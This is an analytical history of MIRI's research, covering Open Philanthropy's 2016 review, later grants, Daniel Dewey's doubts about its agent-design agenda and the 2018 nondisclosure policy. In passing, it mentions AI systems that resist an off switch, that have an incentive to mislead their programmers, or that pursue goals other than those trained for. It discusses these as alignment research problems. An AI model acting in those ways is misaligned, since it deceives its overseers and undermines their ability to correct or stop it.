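Yudkowsky went further in comments that he also wrote beforehand. He expected that any technique people could eventually use in a safe AI would have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. If a MIRI solution looked hard, he took that as a sign that its researchers were still "flailing around". As an example of progress, he described getting beyond jokes that it might be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch, and recognising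 the open problem of how to design an AI that is indifferent to whether someone presses it. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for doing this failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of conceptual progress, because anyone who knew of it would see that there was a problem left to solve.

These comments make it difficult for any technical review to count against MIRI. Proofs that look easy may mean that MIRI has found the simple core of the problem, while proofs that look hard mean that it is still exploring. Open Philanthropy recorded MIRI's prediction that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The prediction is more credible because MIRI made it in advance. But if it was right, the reviews could not show that MIRI had made progress either, and MIRI still needed another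 way to show it.

### The dispute over the choice of papers

Gregory Lewis, who had complained years earlier about MIRI's lack of tangible achievements, argued with Soares online about what the review meant. He thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake by not submitting the work academics would find most impressive, since people already doubted the technical quality of its research. Soares had attributed the disappointing reviews partly to "inferential distance", the unfamiliar background that separated reviewers from MIRI's way of thinking. Lewis thought it much more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He struggled to imagine fairer reviewers, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. He wrote that if even they remained unconvinced, MIRI began to look more like a mystical tradition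 than a research group.

Soares answered that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, which were different from its most impressive papers. He found neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the delays paper very interesting by itself, and MIRI had finished the main proof of the delays paper in less than a week. He cared more that Scott Garrabrant had noticed a conflict between the two papers' methods, which logical induction later resolved. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to turn each paper's idea into a theorem, since it is much harder to tell afterwards how difficult an idea was to think of.

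Soares said that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have replaced those two papers with Andrew Critch's work on cooperation between programs and MIRI's paper on the "grain of truth" problem. The problem is how agents can learn to predict one another when each has to include the others' actual behaviour among the possibilities it considers. MIRI did submit the grain of truth paper, which a mainstream AI conference had accepted, and Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria. MIRI had published only about ten papers on its technical agendas in the relevant fifteen months, so there were few to choose from.

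Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. Dewey had asked which specific failures would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the review, Dewey wrote a summary that revealed many such misunderstandings. Open Philanthropy also misunderstood Soares about the forecasts. He had meant to warn its staff that these papers were weak evidence about MIRI's work, whoever read them. They thought the warning applied only to the outside reviewers, and gave the advisors' reviews significant weight.

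I find Soares's account of these mistakes believable, and it shows that poor communication affected the result, though better communication might not have changed the advisors' minds. A weaker version of Lewis's point still holds. If 100 hours of well-informed and fairly sympathetic effort could not get MIRI's reasoning across, an ordinary donor had no realistic chance of evaluating it, even if the reasoning was good.

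Other donors may have relied on the review instead. With four days left in its 2016 fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35–60% of what past performance would suggest. Lewis suspected that the critical write-up had discouraged donors. Soares saw many possible explanations, including that donors expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. If Lewis was right, the shortfall was not independent evidence of MIRI's quality, because donors were following the judgement of the same few reviewers.

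### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this because it thought MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations, and it tentatively thought the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years.

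Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway, and several of its reasons had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. It also expected the grant to bring more technical people into a small field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. It thought someone could argue for any sum between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of what experts thought of the research.

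Open Philanthropy's doubts about its own judgement also counted in MIRI's favour. Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. That is plausible, but people who find a line of research promising are also more likely to keep thinking about it for years, so the link between experience and optimism is hard to interpret.

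### Dewey's 10%

The 2016 write-up gave conclusions without much of the argument. Dewey gave his own argument in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), where he also quantified his doubts. He began with the best case for HRAD he could construct. The argument was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and that people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough.Emphasis then fell on design: without a satisfying account of how a system should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should develop that account first. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would cause catastrophes, but he doubted that HRAD would produce a usable account.

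Dewey's main reason for doubting that HRAD would apply to advanced AI was the lack of precedent. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about any computable environment and chooses the best actions in it. Dewey could find no case where researchers had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration was much less than MIRI claimed for HRAD. He also thought it might be impossible to approximate an ideal reasoner without losing the properties that made it attractive. He put the chance that HRAD would apply at roughly 25%.

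Dewey also thought HRAD had won fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. MIRI's isolation from universities and its unusual way of writing could explain some of this. But researchers were evidently willing to listen to MIRI on some subjects, since they had taken up other topics it proposed, such as how to specify what an AI should value and how to make it accept correction. The reviews also described the HRAD papers thoughtfully and, as far as Dewey could tell, accurately, which made simple misunderstanding less likely.

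He then considered MIRI's work on decision theory, which pointed the other way. He was fairly sure it was a significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it told him so. Yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers, so he concluded that good work from MIRI could go unrecognised for social reasons. He didn't draw the same conclusion about HRAD because he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied it closely and been convinced. This is a careful way to use expert opinion, but it depends heavily on very few philosophers.

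Given these doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature HRAD field would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after considering other research, especially the idea of training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought such a system would not need to imitate human judgement perfectly, because a system with even a rough understanding of people would ask before doing something drastic. Halving the figure implies that other research would make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped.

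Even at 10%, Dewey wanted somebody to do the work, because few others would do or fund it. He settled on 10% partly out of deference to MIRI. He thought its staff had a good record of thinking about AI risk, and that it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. His estimate therefore partly reflects MIRI's own confidence and can't serve as an independent check on it.

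In a reply to Dewey, Soares called the basic case a decent summary but changed its emphasis. He worried about small early choices that make a system very hard to align later. The designers of the C programming language made a choice like this in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The choice seemed minor, but it was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares did not expect most serious flaws to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would fail to work, or that its developers would see it was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

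He also denied that each HRAD problem corresponded to a particular failure. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons about the physical world will have to deal with it, and a general understanding should help with many kinds of failure. He argued that Bayesian probability had helped machine-learning researchers in this way, and he thought AIXI had been less influential because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. When Dewey asked for an example of a foreseeable failure that HRAD would address, Soares's examples included systems that have an incentive to mislead their programmers, but he claimed only that better understanding would make such problems easier to handle. That may be true of basic research in general, but outsiders have almost no way to test it.

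In the same discussion, a commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had examined it. The commenter estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Several people had looked at it, but they might each have thought of a few objections, decided they were not too serious and never learned what the others had found. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise usefully because he was already writing pseudocode and code. He added that many of its difficulties would also arise for MIRI, though MIRI's ideas were sometimes too vague for anyone to see those difficulties yet. Dewey said he had found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought his approach was promising. That does not show the approach would work, and Christiano himself expected further discussion to reveal more problems with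 it.

Three years later, people were still trying to work out where the two sides differed. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), an attempt to summarise the public debate, describes several possible cases for HRAD and different objections to each, because it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about".

### One favourable review and a much larger grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI in depth after about two years, but it acted sooner and in 2017 recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. It expected the $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It made further grants in 2019 and 2020.

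The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction, from an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. Both the machine-learning community and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's work. It said that it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, and that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical. But it now had a more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

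An example with invented numbers shows how one good review can reasonably count for more than one bad one. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a group is making real progress. Its theory is unfamiliar, so a reviewer will be unimpressed 85% of the time if the progress is real and 95% of the time if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of progress after one unimpressed review is

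0.85 / (0.85 + 0.95) ≈ 47%.

The funder has learned very little, because that review was likely either way. After one favourable review, the probability is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 75%.

A favourable review is rare in both cases, but it is three times as likely if the progress is real.

The calculation changes if the funder asked ten reviewers who judged independently, and an outsider learns only that at least one was favourable. The chance of that is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, if the progress is real, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if it is not. The outsider's probability that the progress is real therefore rises from 50% to 67%. If the outsider also learns that the other nine were unimpressed, it falls to 52%. If all ten were unimpressed, it would be 25%. Bad reviews therefore add up even when each is weak evidence, though more slowly if the reviewers share the same training and blind spots.

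Nobody knows the real percentages, and Open Philanthropy did not say in its announcement how many people it asked about logical induction. The 2016 reviews don't help because they were mostly about other papers. Open Philanthropy knew more about its reviewers than an outsider could, so it may have been right to give this review a lot of weight. A donor who saw only the announcement had less reason to do so. The review was also mainly evidence about the technical quality of one result, and technical quality had been only part of what Open Philanthropy doubted. The advisors' questions about whether such results would make AI safer remained open.

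Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. He lost, and Shulman chose to have the money go to MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought, though the bet was about a funder's opinion, which was much easier to settle than whether the research would work.

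## What the November 2018 nondisclosure policy said and what it withheld

The year after Open Philanthropy's larger grant, MIRI stopped publishing most of its new results. On 22 November 2018 it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". The usual reason to release a result would be some specific benefit to safety.

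MIRI's rule required a reason to publish a result, whereas most scientists publish unless they have a reason not to. A harmless result could therefore stay private for years because nobody had made a case for releasing it. MIRI set no date for reconsidering withheld results and announced no way for outsiders to inspect them. But the rule applied to "most" results, so it allowed exceptions. For example, when Evan Hubinger joined the staff, he and MIRI agreed that his research would stay public by default.

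Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme response so far to worries about publishing dangerous work. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online before peer review. Companies had always kept some commercial secrets, but it was unusual for a charity to keep secrets for safety.

### The research that stayed private

The policy mainly hid a group of projects that MIRI had begun in 2017, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. The most ambitious project aimed to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network. Gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples, changes each of its internal numbers slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The resulting network may work very well, but nobody designed its reasoning or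 can easily follow it.

Soares worried that a capable system trained this way might pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. He compared the problem to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people care about many other things and use birth control. MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent whose products people could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency.

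MIRI also looked for ways to make parts of a system's thinking transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that assigns every expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and rejects programs whose types do not match. Soares told engineers that one attraction of the work was its clear feedback, such as whether the code passed this check or whether somebody had found a proof.

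Outsiders could have used the same feedback by running the programs, changing them and looking for cases where they failed, which nobody could do with an informal intuition about agency. So MIRI withheld its research just as some of it was becoming easier to check.

Readers could only guess at MIRI's technical approach. Bensinger (2018) posted the announcement, *On MIRI's new research directions*, for discussion on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read. One commenter, Charlie Steiner, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He argued that any model that recognises cats will be very complicated, and he doubted that a different kind of model could avoid this. He thought it might at least divide the complexity into reusable pieces small enough for a person to think about. MIRI may have had a good answer, but it had said it would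 not release technical details any time soon.

Soares did mention one result. While working on the new projects, he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how a system can approve of successors that reason as it does. It was on MIRI's public agenda, so a proof would have let outsiders check a success against a goal MIRI had set in advance. Soares wrote that a paper would be out soon "or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into papers. Until it appeared, donors had only his word that he had solved the problem.

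### What MIRI still published

MIRI still published some of its work. Weeks before the announcement, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had begun publishing "Embedded Agency", an illustrated introduction to agent foundations. One of its topics was the risk that an agent's own parts may work against one another. The series gave outsiders a clearer account of the questions behind the programme, but no information about the new software.

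In its fundraising appeal that month, MIRI (2018) linked to further public work on agent foundations. It called these results relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers, one by Soares on tiling agents and one by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three co-authors on whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers intended.

Public research continued over the next two years. The 2020 work included Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism". Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners that may not have the real world among the possibilities they consider. But MIRI (2020) said that most of the work it ran alongside the 2017 projects was also private, and that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

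That warning makes it hard to judge the hidden work by what MIRI published. If the deepest ideas were the most likely to be dangerous, MIRI would have published its less important work, and outsiders would have underrated what it withheld. But the policy also hid dead ends, so outsiders might just as easily have overrated the hidden work. A donor who did not know how MIRI chose what to release could not correct for either error.

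### The risk of speeding up AI

MIRI's most serious reason for secrecy was that alignment research might produce a capabilities insight, an idea that helps people build more powerful AI. Soares used two comparisons to explain when publishing would be safe.

Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a quantity lies between 1.99 and 2.01, its square root lies between 1.410 and 1.418. The bounds show how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster than the ordinary one. If MIRI's discoveries resembled interval arithmetic, they would make AI more reliable without making it arrive sooner, and MIRI should share them as widely as possible.

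Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their algorithms. But it can't by itself recognize cats in photographs, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. A discovery of this kind could look harmless when it was published and speed up AI years later.

Soares thought it was very hard to tell beforehand which comparison would fit a new idea. He accepted that the danger would be smaller if deep learning was already close to producing general AI, since MIRI's theories would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon general AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon. He concluded that MIRI should practise "conservatism and delay", possibly with very long delays.

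This is mainly an argument for delaying publication. Soares acknowledged that MIRI could reduce the danger from AI only if the people building it eventually learned what MIRI had found. A few results might be too dangerous ever to release, but his argument gives no reason to expect that of most. The policy is also not a sign that MIRI had already made a powerful discovery. Before releasing even logical induction, which involved no practical engineering, its researchers had anxiously checked whether it was dangerous.

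The argument is also compatible with confidential outside review. A few reviewers who promised to keep quiet would create far less risk than publication, and MIRI had already shown logical induction to two reviewers in confidence. MIRI also wanted to keep the option of sharing findings with selected groups, such as other safety teams that worked in private. But choosing reviewers was difficult, because the people best qualified to judge a replacement for gradient descent often worked at organisations that could use one. Christiano, for example, was at OpenAI by the time of the announcement.

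### Closed rooms

Soares also argued that open research inhibited the researchers. They knew that any new idea might have dangerous uses and that working out whether it did could take a long time, so many of them shied away from having new ideas. By his account, this affected a wide area that might contain most of the insights MIRI was looking for.

MIRI had tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared outside. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. The new policy extended this arrangement to everyday work. A researcher could tell colleagues about an idea immediately and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to publish it. Soares wrote that the arrangement helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

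David Manheim replied on LessWrong that the problem was familiar from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case they give an attacker ideas. He thought having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses was a real drawback. His experience makes the inhibition more believable, but the evidence that meeting in closed rooms removes it is weaker. That evidence consists of reports from people who knew what the rooms were for. A session that produces more ideas does not necessarily produce better ones, and outsiders had no way to compare the ideas.

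For the method to work, researchers have to trust the promise of privacy before they start talking, but the promise need not cover every finished theorem that later comes out of the conversation. MIRI could have shown selected results to a reviewer without letting the reviewer attend the discussions or read the notes. The argument therefore justifies keeping conversations private, perhaps permanently, much better than it justifies keeping results private.

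### Focus and half-finished ideas

Soares also expected privacy to spare researchers the effort of imagining an audience's reaction and translating new concepts into terms it already uses, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He noted that much early scientific work came from solitary or isolated people, and that many start-up founders valued working in secret.

Ben Pace, another commenter, was persuaded. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and believed those years had taught him to follow his own questions instead of a consensus. The story has the same weakness as MIRI's use of Faraday. It also shows a drawback of isolation, because Grothendieck spent much of that time reinventing a theory of length, area and volume that Henri Lebesgue had published more than forty years earlier.

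The need for focus is a reason to write fewer papers or to write them later, but not to hide a paper that already exists. It also counts against confidential review, because reviewers need long explanations too, as they did in 2016. One review a year would still take much less attention than regular publication.

Soares's remaining reason was that outsiders would lose little. He thought that most of MIRI's work at the time was still "a form of rambling", comparable at best to Faraday's notebooks, and that practical scientists could wait for the ideas to become clearer.

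Some commenters who were not practising engineers did expect to lose something. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make future breakthroughs were probably not researchers yet, and that if they could read MIRI's work now, they would have been thinking along the right lines for years by the time they joined. A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited agency, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

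Hobson suggested that MIRI post rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would still use them. This would answer the complaint that papers take too long to write. But MIRI would first have to decide that each scrap was safe, and the probability theory comparison suggests that such decisions are slow and unreliable. The case for secrecy therefore rests mostly on the fear of capabilities insights. Without that fear, MIRI could have put its unfinished notes online, and their small value would have been a reason not to polish them.

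### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares said he was trying to convey how he saw the decision, not to offer an argument that would persuade any rational person. He also acknowledged the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. It would get less feedback from visitors and scientists elsewhere, and do less to speed up their work. Keeping secrets would create social and practical burdens, and donors would find it harder "to know whether our work is worth supporting".

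MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment through workshops, internships and a summer programme. Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because he thought MIRI's early ideas were of little use to them. He expected MIRI to suffer the remaining drawbacks, including the effect on donors, more or less in full.

Publishing its research had helped MIRI recruit. It usually hired people for agent foundations after getting to know them through online discussions, visits and events. Because they could work on the same public problems, both sides could find out whether they worked well together before anyone took a job. People considering the private projects had much less information, and MIRI wanted to hire many more people for them.

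These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it no longer thought public outreach was what it did best, and money was less scarce. It had raised about $4.3 million between January and late November. Its reserves, which came partly from donors who had been able to read its research, would cover roughly a year and a half of planned spending, including work that later donors could not read.

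Soares expected the policy to speed up research significantly on net. Outsiders could not check this forecast, because they could not see the work and had no more open version of MIRI to compare it with. Two years later MIRI's leaders gave up on the main private project, partly because it was moving too slowly, but we can't tell from this whether it would have gone faster in public.

### Who corrects private research

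There is a good argument that secrecy could improve research even though it makes the research harder to judge. Researchers who have to publish may choose problems because they are likely to yield impressive theorems, or defend an idea in familiar terms before they know whether it is right. In the dispute over the 2016 review, Soares had already distinguished MIRI's most important results from its most impressive papers. His staff had less reason to prefer impressive results if nobody outside MIRI was going to see them.

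MIRI had removed a proxy, in the sense of Goodhart's law, that might have distorted its choices. But researchers in a closed group still want to impress their colleagues and managers, and a small group that hires people with similar tastes may reward ideas for fitting those tastes. Outsiders bring different tastes and do not depend on MIRI's leaders for their jobs.

Outsiders also notice problems in MIRI's work. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found gaps in a published MIRI proof, and John Maxwell soon criticised the announcement itself. Soares had written in it that training a system to optimise for some goal might not produce a system that internally optimises for it. Maxwell objected that MIRI was using "optimise" in two senses. In machine learning the word usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used it for an agent changing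 the world to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common and that using the same word for both caused unnecessary confusion.

MIRI might have had a good reply. But its whole purpose was to clear up confusions, and an outsider had offered to clear up one of its central terms within days of reading about it, which he could do only because the sentence was public.

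The private projects had some internal checks. A computer will reject faulty Haskell code or a faulty formal proof, whatever the author's colleagues think of it. These checks can catch technical errors, but they can't show that a research group has chosen the wrong problem, as most of Open Philanthropy's advisors had suspected MIRI had.

Maxwell also suggested having several independent teams, citing NASA's practice of giving three teams the same specification and letting their programs vote. This works because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Secrecy could help, since teams that never read one another's work are less likely to copy one another's errors. But somebody has to compare the results, and MIRI's policy kept its ideas separate from everyone else's without providing for a comparison. Confidential review would have provided one, as long as the reviewers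 were free to tell donors their conclusions.

MIRI may have given up less outside correction than it seems, because few outsiders had studied its work closely even when most of it was public. Pace found the decision sensible for an institute concerned only with making research progress, but called it a very bad strategy for building a field. That weakens correction too, because a larger field would eventually have contained more people able to find MIRI's mistakes.

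Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about the consequences. OpenAI had an interest in those consequences, since its own charter predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. Some would be easy to observe, such as whether donors kept giving and good researchers still applied. It would be much harder to find out whether any idea MIRI withheld would have done harm, because anyone checking would first have to see the idea.

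## What donors and insiders could report after 2018, and how the programme ended

For the first two years of the policy, MIRI's supporters had to decide how much to give to research they could not read. With most groups, a long gap between papers is a bad sign. Suppose a group that publishes freely has an 80% chance of producing a paper within a year if its project is going well, and a 20% chance if it is going badly. A year without a paper is then four times as likely if the project is going badly. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that it is going well at 20%.

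If a group publishes nothing whether it is succeeding or failing, its silence is equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio of one). An outsider who started with a 50% estimate that the group was succeeding therefore stays at 50% however long the silence lasts. MIRI's rule was slightly looser because it allowed exceptions. If MIRI had a 10% chance each year of releasing a success when it was succeeding, and never announced a failure, two years of silence would lower the estimate from 50% to about 45%.

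Evidence with a likelihood ratio of one gives no reason to change an opinion, so a donor who admired MIRI's work on logical induction had no new reason in 2019 to give up on the institute. But logical induction was a proof about an idealised reasoner, and MIRI's largest project was now an attempt to build new software foundations for AI, partly with newly hired engineers. Being good at such proofs is only modest evidence of being good at building software.

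Donors also had to think about how other groups would respond to their choice. If donors fund secret research they can't check, groups with nothing to show have a reason to claim they have secrets, but refusing to fund it pressures honest groups to reveal something dangerous in order to pay salaries. One solution is for someone both sides trust to read the work and report whether it is any good, and MIRI's largest funder was the obvious candidate.

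### What Open Philanthropy's larger grants showed

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money after the policy than before it. In 2019 it recommended $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the three-year grant from 2017 (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*), and in 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750.

The announcements of these grants do not show that Open Philanthropy had looked at the private research and liked it. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its past write-ups, which dealt mainly with MIRI's published work. Neither announcement assessed the private projects. Open Philanthropy added that a committee had set the size of each grant.

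Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes how the foundation decided grant sizes for several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. The committee's members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read materials the organisations submitted and met to discuss them, including how much more money each group could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to get the final amounts.

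Open Philanthropy chose to average committee members' votes rather than decide by majority or consensus, partly to leave room for individual judgement, which suits a funder that accepts many failures in the hope of a few large successes. But an outsider who sees only the size of the grant can't tell whether the committee was united or had one very enthusiastic member. If five members vote to give a group $0, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $9 million, the average is $3 million, the same as if all five had agreed on that amount, though three wanted to give less. The size of the grant also depends on which other groups were competing for the same budget.

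Open Philanthropy had set up the committee because it found it hard to judge the right size for each grant, and harder still to understand each group's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to hold it to account. It acknowledged that it was not providing the level of "accountability, oversight and vetting" it would ideally like. It also thought that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. This was a fairly direct warning to small donors against treating a grant as a guarantee of quality. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

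The grants probably grew more because MIRI was growing, since an institute that doubles its research staff needs more money whether or not the research is working. By December 2020, MIRI counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy among the roughly $6.4 million it had received that year, or nearly 70%. In 2017 the foundation had expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its support peaked in the same year that MIRI's leaders gave up on their main private project. The money was for general support, so the committee may have had good reasons to give it, but donors could not use the amount to tell how the private research was going.

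### A donor who counted only published work

One independent donor, who worked in finance and wrote under a pseudonym, tried to judge MIRI against other groups. The donor had published a long comparison of AI safety charities every year since 2016. For each comparison, the donor read each group's research from the past year and weighed it against the group's budget, much as a securities analyst compares a company's earnings with its price. The donor concentrated on papers because they were much easier to measure than outreach or influence.

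The donor had given to MIRI for many years because its work seemed groundbreaking and no one else was likely to do it. In December 2018, a few weeks after the new policy, the donor stopped, mainly because MIRI no longer disclosed enough to justify a donation in good faith. MIRI also had a larger budget than almost any other group in the comparison and about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. The donor gave that year's money to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which published a lot, and to a small institute that studied global catastrophes.

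The donor did not accuse MIRI of anything, and agreed that some safety research might have to be secret. But a group might also keep quiet because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, which suggested they at least believed the work was important, but the donor pointed out that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects.

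One remedy the donor considered was confidential review, in which major donors could read the secret research and endorse the institute. The donor knew of no such arrangement, but acknowledged that MIRI might be keeping one secret. Another possibility was to rely on staff to report any wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas, but this would not expose a mistaken research programme that employees honestly believed in.

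A researcher whose work MIRI funded objected that donors could still judge an organisation by its public output, whether or not it had other output. On this view, money spent on private research is like a charity's overheads. Donors should judge a charity by how much good it does per dollar, the argument goes, and one with high overheads can still do more than one with low overheads.

This is correct, but it is a demanding standard for MIRI. Suppose one group spends $6 million a year, including $2 million on public research, while another spends $2 million and produces public research of the same value. Judged on public work alone, the smaller group is three times as cost-effective. The larger group can make up the difference only through its private work, whose value the donor cannot estimate.

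Valuing the private work at zero almost certainly underestimates it, since it has some chance of being valuable. Doing so makes more sense as a rule about incentives, because a donor who gives credit for unseen work will also reward groups that have done none. The rule undervalues a secretive group that is doing excellent research, and the donor accepted that. MIRI could afford to lose such donors as long as a few large ones stayed, and its budget kept growing.

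### MIRI's scores for its own progress

With little else to go on, outsiders depended heavily on what MIRI reported about itself. MIRI already did this more systematically than most research groups. Since 2015 it had forecast its progress in each research area for the coming year and later scored the result. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant took over the forecasts from Soares. On their scale, 1 meant limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The score depended mostly on the year's most important result, so one large result counted for more than many small ones.

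Each cell below gives the forecast, then MIRI's own later score. Error tolerance is the study of systems that accept correction when their programmers have made mistakes.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and realistic world-models | 3, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 2, then 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | 3 |
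| Vingean reflection | 3, then 3 | 1, then 4 | 1, then 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3, then 1 | 3, then 1 | 1, then 2 | 2 |
| Specifying what an AI should value | 1, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 1 |

Eight of the fifteen forecasts match the scores exactly, and the average miss is a little under one point. Guessing 3 every time would have missed by about 1.1 points on average. MIRI did somewhat better than this, but fifteen forecasts are too few to show much skill.

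MIRI also changed its categories in 2018, which made the record look better. It put most of the last three areas into one category, robust delegation, which is about how to build a capable agent that people can trust with a task. For 2016 the new category shows a forecast of 3 and a score of 4, a near miss, although MIRI had expected its progress to come from error tolerance and specifying values, and it came from Vingean reflection instead. MIRI pointed this out itself and said that readers should count it as several failed predictions, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to look accurate.

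The more serious problem is that the same small group made the forecasts, did the research and awarded the scores. "Modest" progress in decision theory had no fixed meaning, so MIRI could score it 3 every year and no one could dispute it. The 5 for 2016 is easier to assess because MIRI published logical induction that year, and readers can judge whether it deserves the top score. To check any other score, an outsider has to find the results behind it and judge them in the same way.

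MIRI's forecasts for 2018 included research it had not written up yet but left out research it did not expect to make public soon, so they did not cover the projects it was about to describe as its new direction. MIRI could have kept forecasting those in private and still given outsiders something to check. For example, it could have written a dated list of technical milestones and published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone edits them. If MIRI released the list years later, readers could confirm that it had not rewritten its goals to match its results.

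### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In its December 2019 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) reported that it was growing. Two years earlier it had planned to hire around ten research staff. It had since hired eight, and a ninth, due to start in February, would bring the research team to 20. It had spent around $6 million that year, more than the $4.4–5.5 million it had forecast, and expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020. It also hoped to add around ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Donors could check most of these figures, but a research group can meet its hiring targets without making progress in its research.

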